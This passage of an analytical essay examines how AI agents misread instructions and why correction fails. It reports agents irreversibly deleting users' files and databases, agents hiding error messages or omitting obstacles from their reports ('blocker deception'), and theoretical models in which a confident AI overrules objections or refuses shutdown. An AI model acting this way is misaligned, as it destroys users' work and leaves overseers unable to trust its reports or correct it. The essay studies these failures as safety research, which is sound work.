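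The agents could also discover the September and July errors by themselves, because the results differed from what they had intended. If an assistant misreads "clear out" and empties a folder, the result matches what it intended, so the empty folder doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Confirmation, backups and permissions

A confirmation step blocks a risky command until a person approves it, even when the agent is sure enough to go ahead under the earlier calculation. After the July case, Antipov recommended requiring approval for any command that changes a database's structure or deletes data. He also recommended separate test databases, read-only access by default and a preview of each change.

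But people can judge a request for approval only by the information it contains. In September, an honest request would have been "May I delete the old mirror?" The developer had asked for a new mirror and would probably have said yes. A dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it, might not have helped much either, because files reached through a junction can appear to be inside the mirror. The total number of files would have been harder to miss, since the script was about to delete some 55,000 files from a mirror that held about 7,000. A confirmation step is more useful if it shows people a fact like this, which doesn't depend on the agent's understanding of the situation.

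An agent with permission to delete one thing can also delete another by mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records a complaint by the investor Nick Davidov about Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents. Its task was to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, but Davidov said it deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent explained that its script had deleted what it thought was a separate empty folder. Apple's support staff later helped Davidov recover the photos through iCloud.

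Frequent confirmations also wear people down. If somebody clicks "yes" forty times a day, the forty-first click may not involve much thought.

Backups reduce the harm a mistake does, from 50 towards 2 in the earlier example, but not the chance of making one. Cross argues that a backup should be somewhere the agent can't reach, and the cases support this. Dropbox's version history survived in November, while the Git history in September was on the same disk as the files and the script damaged both. A backup also has to be recent and complete, and no backup can reverse some actions, such as sending an email that a client has already read.

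Trying to restore data can cause further loss, since the agent may also be wrong about the repair. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error.

An agent can often choose a reversible version of the same action. The designer's assistant could move the finished projects to a holding folder and delete them after 30 days. The designer then has a month to object if the assistant misread "clear out", and the delay only uses some disk space. This is probably the best low-effort remedy for a misunderstanding, because it works even if the assistant is certain of its reading. It doesn't help a designer who first looks for the files in the second month, and it is a poor choice for someone who wants private records gone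 today.

Limiting an agent's permissions protects files whatever the agent believes. Claude needed to change Baude's old notes, but it didn't need permission to delete the current syllabus. Such limits take work to set up, and they aren't always available. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that restricts which files its commands can touch, but the September developer was using Windows, where Antipov notes that the sandbox doesn't run without WSL2, an added layer that runs Linux.

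Safeguards can also fail while people are testing them. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a test that itself caused the loss. According to the headline, a collision between variables was to blame, and an automatic switch to an older model may have contributed. That explanation does not involve any misunderstanding of what someone wanted.

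### Learning when one mistake is too many

Most mathematical guarantees about learning assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. They usually concern regret, the difference between the reward the learner gets and the reward it would have got by following the best available policy. A typical algorithm tries every kind of action and gradually stops choosing the bad ones, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

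Self-correction fails if a single bad action does permanent harm. Suppose an agent finds two unlabelled buttons, one that archives a folder and one that destroys it. Trying both will teach the agent which is which, but it will also destroy the folder. Pressing neither protects the folder, but the agent never learns to archive anything.

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell gave the learner another option in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025). It can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. The payoff *μ*ₜ in round *t* is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe. Over *T* rounds, the learner tries to maximise the product

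*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_*T*

which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Multiplying the chances makes small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each task has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a disaster (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Plaut and colleagues first proved that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

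They then showed that the agent can do much better if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough for standard algorithms to learn in settings where mistakes aren't fatal, and if the agent can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. Under these conditions, there is an algorithm for which both regret and the rate of asking approach zero over time. Roughly, the agent acts by itself in situations close to ones where the mentor has already guided it, and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. A companion paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the approach to settings where each action changes the situations the agent will face later, sometimes irreversibly.

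These theorems partly answer the worry about irreversible actions. An agent can learn without causing a disaster by asking many questions at first and fewer as it gains experience. The guarantee requires only that the agent notice when a situation is new, whether or not it feels unsure.

That can be hard to notice. The September agent had completed ten tasks on the same project without trouble, so the eleventh would have looked familiar. It was dangerous because some of the folders were junctions. If the agent judged similarity in a way that treated junctions as folders, it would have had no reason to ask. The designer's request presents the same difficulty. If the assistant has often emptied download folders for other people, "clear out the old project files" may seem like the same kind of task.

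The theorems also measure the agent against its mentor, so the agent inherits the mentor's mistakes. If the designer carelessly approves a deletion in the first week, the agent may learn to make similar deletions without asking.

### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on when their models should stop and ask. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways around the delay, such as sending a question and working on something else in the meantime, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. But it also says Claude should be especially cautious about potentially destructive actions, because the moment just before one is usually when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

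Asking a question takes about the same effort at any point in a task, but it is most useful just before the agent gives up an option for good. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning.

The constitution has separate advice for an agent that meets an obstacle, such as a failed test or a confirmation step that would slow it down. Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real or that a safeguard doesn't apply, and should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real. This was the right advice for the July agent if it thought the database was temporary, but if it didn't know what the command would do, it had no such conclusion to question.

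OpenAI's Model Spec tells a model to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking, much as Christiano's definition would. Since September 2025 it has also covered agents that work on their own for long periods. These agents should stay within a scope agreed with the user, including which side effects the user will accept and when the agent should check back. They should also keep unintended side effects small and tell the user about them.

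Neither document guarantees that a model will behave this way, because training may instil the rules imperfectly. How a model applies the rules also depends on what it believes. In September, if the assistant had paused before the deletion, it would have asked about the mirror, which the developer had already agreed to replace. Agreeing on a scope does little to protect the designer from the original misunderstanding, because an assistant that takes "clear out" to mean "delete" will see the deletion as the task itself, not a side effect.

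## People who do not notice the error

An assistant that believes its task is to delete files will see nothing wrong with an empty folder, so someone else has to notice the mistake, and usually only the designer can. The argument for self-correction depends on the designer noticing the mistake and pointing it out.

### How people repair misunderstandings

People constantly correct each other's misunderstandings. The sociologist Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, used recordings of everyday talk to explain how. A listener's answer shows how they understood the previous remark, so the first speaker can correct any misunderstanding at once. Schegloff calls this "third position repair", because the remark comes first, the answer second and the repair third.

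In a recording from a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing out shelters. The officer explains that the question was about roads, and the engineer begins again with the closed roads. The engineer's first answer made the misunderstanding obvious, so neither had to look for it.

Sometimes the listener notices the misunderstanding first. A visitor asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and the receptionist reaches for the one on her desk. When the visitor asks for one that hangs on the wall, the receptionist says, "Oh, you want one." She had apparently thought the visitor only needed to look up a date. Schegloff found only a handful of repairs this late, because people had already caught most misunderstandings. After this point, people have no regular opportunity to catch them.

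For a repair to happen, the answer has to reveal the misreading, and the first speaker has to recognise it and choose to mention it. In one of Schegloff's recordings, a man with a suspended driving licence tells a radio host that he works at a driving school. The host seems to take him for an instructor and asks what he does there. The caller, who only runs errands to the motor vehicle office, can't make sense of the question, so at first he can't correct the assumption. In another call, a woman asks whether her sister's husband has skipped golf, and the sister answers about herself. The woman notices the mistake but doesn't mention it. She sympathises, then asks about the husband again as if for the first time.

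The worst failure comes from a radio phone-in during the Vietnam War. The host and a caller are discussing both Vietnam and Korea, and each keeps saying "there". The caller says that American troops are there for the United Nations, meaning Korea. The host thinks he means Vietnam and tells him to check his facts and change newspapers. By the end they are almost shouting. They discover the misunderstanding only because the caller rings back that night with an almanac. Both men had noticed during the first call that something was wrong, but each blamed the other's ignorance.

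An AI agent can make a misunderstanding harder to repair by telling the person too little. The assistant's report that it has cleared the folder fits both readings of the request, so the designer can't tell from it that the assistant misunderstood. The empty folder and the unchanged archive drive would reveal the mistake, but the designer may not look at either for months.

### How often people miss the signs

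People miss many signs of an error even when the signs are plain. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, asked pairs of students to chat by instant message for 15 minutes. In the first study, the partners had differently coloured copies of a cartoon of five famous people and had to find the differences. A second pair did the same with a cartoon of five other people. Four times during the chat, for 30 seconds each time, the software secretly sent each student's messages to somebody in the other pair, so a student could receive a remark about a celebrity who wasn't in their cartoon.

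Afterwards, the researchers told participants that half of them had received some messages meant for someone else, and offered $3 for correctly guessing whether they were in that half. Only 11 of 19 students guessed that they were. In a second study, students discussed which famous people they would most and least like to spend a day with, and 10 of 15 guessed correctly. Galantucci and Roberts then excluded the cases where the crossed messages might have been hard to notice, and 8 of the remaining 26 students had still missed them. Before the experiment, the researchers had described a similar scenario to 20 students and professors, and all 20 expected people to notice.

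The samples were small, so the rates are uncertain. Across the two studies, 62% noticed, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 78%. The true share may also be lower, because some students probably guessed. When the researchers ran the same tasks without crossing any conversations, 6 of 20 students still thought theirs had been crossed.

Galantucci and Roberts suggest two explanations. People expect what they hear to be relevant, so they may find a way to make sense of a stray remark. Correcting someone can also be awkward, so people often avoid it. The first explanation may apply to AI agents too. If the designer can't find a project, it is natural to assume the assistant filed it somewhere sensible.

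Speakers are also poor judges of whether a listener has understood them. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, had people say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning. According to a university news report on the study (Schonwlad, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*), forty speakers each read 16 sentences to a listener. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man might have the gun. The researchers had told the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous, but the speakers still relied too much on their tone of voice.

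Listeners misunderstood 39% of the sentences, and were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study probably found that speakers failed to recognise 46% of the misunderstandings. The news report says instead that speakers were wrong 46% of the time when they thought they had succeeded, but that is inconsistent with its other figures, while the first reading fits them. If the first reading is right, even speakers who objected to every misunderstanding they noticed would have objected to only about half of all misunderstandings.

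People who overheard the sentences and knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker had conveyed it. This suggests that a colleague who knows what the designer wants might be better than the designer at judging whether an instruction is clear.

*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) shows that speakers and listeners can both fail to notice a misunderstanding. In the study, 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sat back to back. One person said a phrase such as "What have you been up to?" and tried to convey one of four meanings, which ranged from friendly interest to a suspicion of infidelity. The listener chose which of the four was meant. Listeners chose correctly 44% of the time but believed they had done so 85% of the time. Speakers thought they had succeeded 70% of the time.

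In 61% of cases, both people believed the phrase had been understood, and in 48% of those they were wrong. About 29% of all attempts (0.61 × 0.48) therefore ended in a misunderstanding that neither person suspected. People were only slightly more confident when they had succeeded, so their confidence was little help in detecting these errors.

The researchers chose phrases that were easy to misunderstand, so these rates would be far too high for ordinary requests. Listeners also couldn't reply, which rules out the kind of repair Schegloff describes. The researchers acknowledge that their results apply more directly to emails and notes than to conversation. Giving an agent a written instruction and leaving it to work for an hour falls between these cases. The agent could reply before starting, but if it just begins, the designer learns no more about its interpretation than these speakers learned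 about their listeners'.

### What silence is worth as evidence

Schegloff observes that people may treat a remark as understood once it has passed the points where they usually correct misunderstandings. He adds that this test is not foolproof. Its reliability depends on how often people object when someone has misread them.

Suppose the assistant starts with a 20% chance of having misread what the designer means by "clear out". It handles one batch of projects a month, and each month the designer says nothing. Let *q* be the initial chance of a misreading and *d* the chance that the designer objects to a misreading in any one month. Assume that the designer never objects to a correct reading, and has a fresh chance to notice a wrong one each month. After *n* silent months, Bayes' rule gives

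*P*(misreading | *n* silent months) = *q*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*q*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + (1 − *q*)]

The table compares a designer who objects to 30% of misreadings with one who objects to 90%.

| Silent months | Chance of a misreading if *d* = 30% | Chance of a misreading if *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 0.025% |

If the designer objects to 30% of misreadings but the assistant assumes 90%, then after three months without an objection it will put the chance of a misreading near 0.03%, when it should be about 8%. The assistant has updated correctly on the evidence it has, but it is wrong about how often the designer objects, and each month without an objection makes the consequences of that mistake worse.

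The mistake also affects how long the assistant keeps asking questions. With the earlier threshold of about 1.7%, an assistant that assumes 90% will stop asking after two silent months, while one that knows the true figure will keep asking until the eighth.

Even the 8% may be too low, because the designer may not have a new chance of noticing the error each month. Suppose that 30% of designers check the archive drive after the first clear-out and the rest never look at it. One month of silence then lowers the chance of a misreading to 14.9%. Further silence doesn't lower it any more, because designers who didn't check the first time never will, so the assistant learns almost nothing from ten years without a complaint.

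An assistant can't learn *d* from complaints alone, because errors that nobody notices produce no complaints. The coding-agent study by Tang and colleagues has the same limitation. Somebody has to examine work that drew no complaint. If the designer and the assistant review 50 finished tasks and find ten misreadings, and the designer had objected to three of them, the best estimate of *d* is 30%. The review takes time, but it can correct how the assistant interprets silence on thousands of later tasks.

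The right figure for *d* also depends on the task. The designer will probably notice a misspelt client name on a poster, but not the deletion of a project that nobody has opened since 2022. If the assistant learns from work on posters that the designer is quick to complain, it will treat the designer's silence about the archive as stronger evidence that nothing is wrong than it is.

### When the person cannot see the result

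Someone who judges an AI's work by what they can see may even teach it to hide its mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. In one example, an agent installs software and a person sees only the log. The agent can discard a command's error messages by adding a short instruction to it. When part of the log is empty, the person has to guess whether the agent hid an error there.

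Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the person and never attempting it is worth 0. If the log shows the error, the person rates the run −5. If the log is empty, the person assigns probability *p* to a hidden failure and rates the run −5*p*. If *p* is 20%, that rating is −1. Hiding the error therefore raises the agent's rating by 4, although the installation has failed either way.

The person could become more suspicious, but a higher *p* lowers the rating of an agent whose log is empty because it stopped before doing any damage. If every empty log gets a −5, agents have a reason to fill their logs with signs of success, whether or not anybody needs them.

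Even an agent with no wish to deceive could conclude from people's ratings that they like short, clean logs and would rather not hear about errors. Each good rating for a clean log would strengthen this honest misunderstanding, so the person's feedback would not only fail to correct the agent's belief but push it further from the truth.

Better access to the results helps only if the person uses it. The designer could ask for a full list of deleted files, and the software could log every error message, but somebody would still have to read them.

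### When there is too much to check, or nothing looks wrong

Checking an assistant's work becomes less worthwhile as the assistant improves. Suppose checking a task takes the designer one minute and catching a misreading saves 60 minutes. If the assistant misreads 20 tasks in every 100, checking saves an average of 12 minutes per task, so the designer should check. If it misreads only one in 100, checking saves an average of 0.6 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes, so a sensible designer stops.

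If checks catch every error, the worse assistant leaves no unnoticed errors, while the better one leaves one in every 100 tasks. The designer still does better with the second assistant, because the occasional losses add up to less than the burden of constant checking. But its rare misunderstandings last longer because nobody is looking for them. This is a bad trade-off if a single error can cause a loss far greater than 60, especially if the designer underestimates how bad the worst error could be.

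Some people also lack the knowledge to check. The designer can tell whether a poster looks right, but probably can't tell whether a script for the studio's website will lose orders when two clients pay at once. An expert could test the script, but the designer can only see that the page loads, and could study the result carefully without finding anything to object to.

A wrong result can also look exactly like the right one. Suppose the designer asks the assistant to archive projects that finished more than two years ago. The assistant instead uses the date someone last opened each project, and gets 95 out of 100 right. If the designer picks ten projects at random and checks them carefully, there is a 58% chance that all ten will be correct, which would give the designer good reason to trust the wrong rule.

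Familiarity can make people overconfident too. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) tested whether people judge their understanding better when a foreign language resembles their own. Italians overestimated their understanding more when they heard Spanish than when they heard Northern Jiangsu Chinese, while Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more with Northern Jiangsu Chinese. People were more confident with the closer language, which partly explained why they overestimated more. The study was about human speech, so applying it directly to AI would be a stretch, but it suggests that an assistant that uses the designer's own vocabulary for paper and ink could seem to understand more than it does.

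### When the person's wishes shift to fit the error

A misunderstanding can also disappear because the principal changes. In the notation of Christiano's definition, the assistant believes the designer wants *ŵ*, but the designer wants *w*. Correction should move *ŵ* towards *w*. But if the designer gets used to what the assistant does, *w* may move towards *ŵ* instead. After a year of empty folders, the designer might decide that old work is clutter and that a studio should only look forward. The assistant's belief would then be true, and the designer would have no complaint.

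A change in what someone prefers is often harmless. People discover what they like by trying things, and a designer who grumbles about a new filing system in March might sincerely prefer it by May. Dai worried about cases where the change is a kind of damage, and thought a well-meaning AI could cause it by accident.

Dai's argument starts from the fact that machine-learning systems often behave badly in situations unlike those they learned from. People can also construct "adversarial examples", inputs that cause a system to give a badly wrong answer. Dai saw no reason to think that human values are any more robust. He suspected that people's values are a sensible guide only in a small range of possible situations, and may be close to random outside it. An AI that searches for whatever a person would like most might unintentionally leave that range. It would in effect be searching for adversarial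 examples, because an option that exploits a flaw in someone's judgment can appeal to them more than anything that is good for them.

Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it seemed. He pointed out that people can reason explicitly as well as react, so they should be able to tell when their quick judgments have become unreliable. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that the two ways of thinking can check each other, but said that both can be wrong in the same direction, or people can be so confident in one that they ignore the other. He thought this check was often good enough against other people but would probably fail against a much more powerful optimiser. He suggested that cults and conspiracy theories show it already fails sometimes.

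Dai gave two reasons why an AI that sincerely shares its user's concerns may still corrupt the user's values. First, many people don't worry about such corruption, and an AI that adopts their level of concern won't worry much either. Second, an AI that does worry may not know how to ask for help safely, since the question itself could influence the person. It may be so cautious that it can't decide anything, or, with less caution, do the damage it was trying to avoid.

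Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that some inputs make people behave badly by their own standards, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone. But he regarded this as a different problem from intent alignment, with different solutions. People have preferences about how their own values change, and an AI that is trying to do what they want should respect those preferences. He also suggested that a system could take correction from an idealised version of people, or from people deliberating in a safe environment, rather than from people as they are.

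In the designer's case, Christiano's answer means that the assistant should check whether the designer is happy now and also consider whether the designer would have approved of how the change came about. The designer would probably approve of coming to prefer an empty folder after trying both systems, but probably not of coming to prefer it because the assistant never mentioned that the old projects were gone.

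Dai objected that people can also be wrong about how they want their values to change. Someone might ask for help with a way of thinking that would lock them into a mistake. Christiano replied that "want" in his definition already involves some idealisation. In ordinary English, an assistant has made a mistake if it fails to mention something that would completely change its employer's mind.

This reply gives the assistant a better target, which is what the designer would have thought under better conditions. But the actual designer is content and can't report that the assistant has missed it, so the assistant has to work it out for itself or ask someone whose views it hasn't shaped. Dai and Christiano argued from general considerations and had no measurements of how often assistants change people's wishes, so it isn't clear how large this problem is. Where it does occur, waiting for complaints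 won't help, because the people affected no longer want to complain.

### Whether the system can report its own doubts

If people miss so much, an honest assistant could tell them where it might be wrong, for example by writing, "I wasn't sure whether you wanted these projects archived or deleted." The designer would then not have to discover the ambiguity.

This works only if the assistant doubts its reading, and an assistant that is certain has no doubt to report. The assistant then has to mention the doubt, and the designer has to take it in. Evidence from 2026 shows problems with the last two steps.

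In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

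OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the problem "blocker deception". The name suggests a bad motive, but an omission alone doesn't show whether a model hid an obstacle or failed to see that it mattered. Either way, the person gets a report that gives them no reason to check. The result also shows that a model can get better at avoiding improper actions while getting worse at disclosure. The success of the added instructions is encouraging because it suggests that at least some of the omissions are easy to prevent.

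A missing file is also one of the easier problems to report because the agent runs into it, whereas a doubt about what someone meant may never come up during the work.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined the last step, whether people take in what a model tells them. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. Each prompt contained a false statement but asked for something else. In one, a student preparing for an exam asks for search terms related to the statement, and in another, a professor asks for academic papers. The researchers looked at whether and how the model pointed out the error.

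Models pushed back in 65.3% of these responses. They generally did so less often than when the user asked whether the statement was true, so they sometimes failed to mention an error they could recognise. They also pushed back less against a statement from a textbook than against one from a friend. In 29.4% of all responses, they mixed criticism with praise or agreement, and the agreement usually came first. When models pushed back, they typically said explicitly that the claim was wrong less than half the time. Otherwise, they used softer phrases, such as calling it an oversimplification.

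The researchers then showed some of the students' responses to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading a model's response. Depending on the group, the responses contained explicit refutation, indirect pushback, agreement followed by indirect pushback, or agreement alone. To imitate a real student's purpose, the researchers also asked people to list search terms from each response.

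Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved people's ratings in the right direction. Even then, most ratings remained wrong or undecided:

| Type of response | English speakers' ratings that called the statement inaccurate | German speakers' ratings that called the statement inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

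Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only responses that agreed first and then pushed back indirectly significantly changed their ratings for the better. The study averaged only 25 people for each type of response in each language, and the Chinese speakers were also more highly educated, so it supports few conclusions about Chinese readers in general. But the result is evidence against assuming that blunt wording works best for everyone.

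The length of the responses probably contributed to the problem. Responses to requests for information averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines were pushback. The participants were also looking for search terms, much as a designer who opens the assistant's report may be looking for the word "done".

The study tested corrections of a user's factual mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence about an assistant's doubts over its own interpretation. People might be more attentive to "I may have deleted the wrong files" than to a correction about sunspots. But the participants came from Prolific, which gives them an incentive to be attentive, and many have experience evaluating AI, so busy users may do worse.

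The researchers also tried a simple remedy, making each response begin with "Wait a minute". This made models push back more and often reduced the praise and agreement around the criticism. It also made some models object to true statements. False alarms like these can wear people down, as frequent confirmations do.

An assistant can avoid part of this difficulty by reporting what it did as well as what it doubts. Even if it is certain what "clear out" means, it can report that it deleted 40 projects and kept no copies. If its report begins "I permanently deleted 40 finished projects", the designer can see the misreading and reply "No, I meant archive them", much as the press officer did with the engineer. That report could be enough to save the archive if deleted projects also stay in a holding folder for 30 days.

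The assistant still has to choose which facts to put in that sentence. If it correctly moves the projects to the archive drive but overwrites their dates, it will report the move. The date changes might appear on the fourth page of a complete list of changes, because the assistant doesn't know that the dates matter.

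## Confident misreadings that explain correction away

Even if the designer notices the deletions in time and objects, the assistant still has to decide what the objection means. People sometimes object by mistake, and an assistant that is very sure of its reading may decide that the designer is doing so.

### What an objection does to a confident belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds. An assistant that is 99% sure that "clear out" means "delete" puts the odds at 99 to 1. After an objection,

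new odds = old odds × *P*(objection | reading is right) / *P*(objection | reading is wrong)

Suppose the assistant thinks that the designer's reactions are mistaken 5% of the time, so it expects the designer to object to 5% of correct readings and 95% of wrong ones. An objection then lowers the odds that its reading was correct by a factor of 19, to about 5.2 to 1, so the assistant is still about 84% sure that it was right.

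Whether the assistant carries on depends on the stakes. With the earlier figures of 10 for a right deletion and −60 for a wrong one, deleting the folder is better than leaving it alone only if the assistant is more than about 86% sure that deletion is right. So it should stop, even though it thinks the designer is probably mistaken. If it wrongly believes there is a backup and puts the loss at 5, it needs to be only 33% sure, so it goes on deleting.

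If the objections are independent, so that one mistaken objection doesn't make another more likely, a second objection divides the odds by 19 again and lowers the assistant's confidence to about 21.5%. Under the same assumption, even an assistant that starts out 99.9999% sure falls to about 29% after just five objections.

But the assistant may attribute both objections to the same cause. Suppose it thinks that mistaken objections come from designers who are sentimental about old work and don't know what they want. Such a designer would object every time, but so would one the assistant had misread. The second objection is equally likely in either case, so the assistant stays about 84% sure however many more follow.

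Repeating the complaint won't help the designer much in that case. It might help to give evidence that sentimentality wouldn't explain, such as a client's order for a reprint of a poster from 2022.

### When answers can mislead

A small risk of misleading answers can remove a confident system's reason to defer, even if it follows Bayes' rule perfectly. Neth shows this with the more confident version of Rob's hotel booking, with a range from −10 to 90. If Alice's answer is always right, deferring is worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40.

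Now suppose that a fraction *e* of Alice's answers are the opposite of what she prefers. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Rob thinks there is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel, by 45 on average, and a 10% chance that she would dislike it, by 5 on average. If Rob defers, it books only when she says yes, so deferring is worth

0.9(1 − *e*) × 45 + 0.1*e* × (−5) = 40.5 − 41*e*

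This falls below 40 once *e* passes 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Rob then does better, by its own estimate, to book without asking.

The threshold depends heavily on Rob's confidence. If the range runs from −*m* to *n*, the same calculation gives

*e* = *m*² / (*m*² + *n*²)

In the less confident version, where the range is −40 to 60, Rob should keep deferring until about 31% of Alice's answers are misleading. If the range were −1 to 99, one misleading answer in about 9,800 would be enough for Rob to stop deferring. A system that is confident enough will have no reason to defer to people, however reliable they are.

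This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which is about listening, meaning that Rob hears Alice's answer and then makes its own choice. Deferring means letting her answer decide. If 2% of answers mislead, deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening is worth 40, which is no more than booking at once, because Rob will book regardless of her answer. Neth calls this incentive to listen "cold comfort".

At an error rate of 2%, a "no" leaves Rob thinking it about 84% likely that she would dislike the hotel. Rob books it anyway, because it expects her to lose only 5 if she dislikes the hotel and to gain 45 if she likes it. So a system can overrule a correction that it thinks is probably right, if it also thinks the person doesn't mind very much.

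Overruling a person is sometimes right. If Alice says no because she has confused the hotel with a worse one, Rob would do her a favour by booking it. A referee raised this objection with Neth, who agrees that Rob is acting rationally given its beliefs, and that its behaviour seems acceptable from outside if those beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. Specifying the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard, and Rob's obedience depends on those beliefs once answers can mislead. With strange enough beliefs, an AI could carry out Russell's plan to fix the climate, turning the sky orange, without asking anyone.

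*Human Control* (2023) shows the same dependence. It proves that an agent in an assistance game will obey shutdown requests under four conditions, one of which is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, expects less trouble when the danger is extreme. A shutdown request is credible evidence that carrying on could end in catastrophe, and people can say how worried they are. An agent that cares about their wishes should then take the worst outcomes more seriously, and may come to prefer being off. It would resist an emphatic warning only if it were badly confused about what people want or largely unconcerned with it. Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts this has to argue for it, since it doesn't follow from the fact that AI systems won't always do what people want.

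An emphatic correction can sharply lower the assistant's confidence in its reading. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure it has understood the designer, who then shouts that it is destroying the studio's only copies. If the assistant thinks such an outburst would follow half of all misreadings but only one in a thousand correct readings, its confidence drops to about 17%.

However, an honest misunderstanding can involve the kind of confusion that Thorstad asks opponents to argue for, and it doesn't have to be about anything as obvious as human extinction. If Alice would rate the booking at −500, no protest from her can convince Rob of that, because he has ruled out any rating below −10.

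### Hypotheses that leave out the truth

Rob's model is misspecified, because its hypotheses about Alice don't include the true one. Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying its old probability, so a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays at 0, whatever the system observes. More evidence only shifts probability among the other hypotheses.

Suppose the designer's assistant considers two readings of "clear out": delete every finished project, or delete only those more than two years old. The designer then complains about losing a five-year-old project. Both readings called for that deletion, so the complaint is equally surprising under each and doesn't change the odds between them. The assistant has no third reading, so it treats the complaint as the designer's mistake. If the designer complains about losing a recent project instead, the assistant becomes more confident that it should delete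 only the old ones, which is still wrong.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how gaps like this affect obedience. In its model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to obey. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot treats the orders as evidence of how much the person cares about features of an action, and picks the action that scores best on its estimate.

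If its model of the person is correct, the best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and does better if the person makes mistakes. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was the best available. The more mistakes the person made, the more the robot eventually gained by overruling them, but the longer it took to learn what they wanted.

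The advantage can disappear when the robot doesn't know about all the features that matter. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

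A version of the designer's request shows why. Suppose archiving leaves a list of links in the folder, so that it frees less space and looks less tidy than deleting. The assistant could score its options like this:

| Action | Space freed | Tidiness | Work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Archive | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave alone | −1 | −1 | 1 |

An assistant that knows only about space and tidiness will never rank archiving above both deleting the folder and leaving it alone. If it thinks the designer likes space and tidiness, it will prefer deleting, and if it thinks the designer hates them, it will prefer leaving the folder alone. The order "archive them" makes no sense to it, so it doesn't obey. Once it knows that people may want to preserve their work, the order has an obvious explanation. If preservation counts twice as much as each of the other features, archiving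 scores 2 and the alternatives score 0.

How the robot estimates the person's wishes also matters. One method picks whichever wishes make the person's orders most likely and ignores what the robot believed beforehand. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot using this method will follow its first order if any wishes it can represent would make that order best. Its behavior also doesn't change if it is wrong about how often the person makes mistakes. The robot that would do best with a perfect model has neither safeguard, because it weighs each order against its earlier beliefs. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

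Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a more stubborn kind of error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one whose value depends on a fact about the person, *θ*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code:

true value of the risky action = 2 − 52*θ*

value according to the faulty robot = 2 + 52*θ*

If *θ* is 1, the risky action is worth −50 to the person, but the faulty robot calculates that it is worth 54. The person orders the robot to shut down, which is worth 0. The robot refuses because it calculates that the risky action is worth more than 0 whatever *θ* is. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and *θ* is 1, so these losses average 2.5 per game across all games. Since no one can gain more than 2 in a game, people lose on average whatever orders they give.

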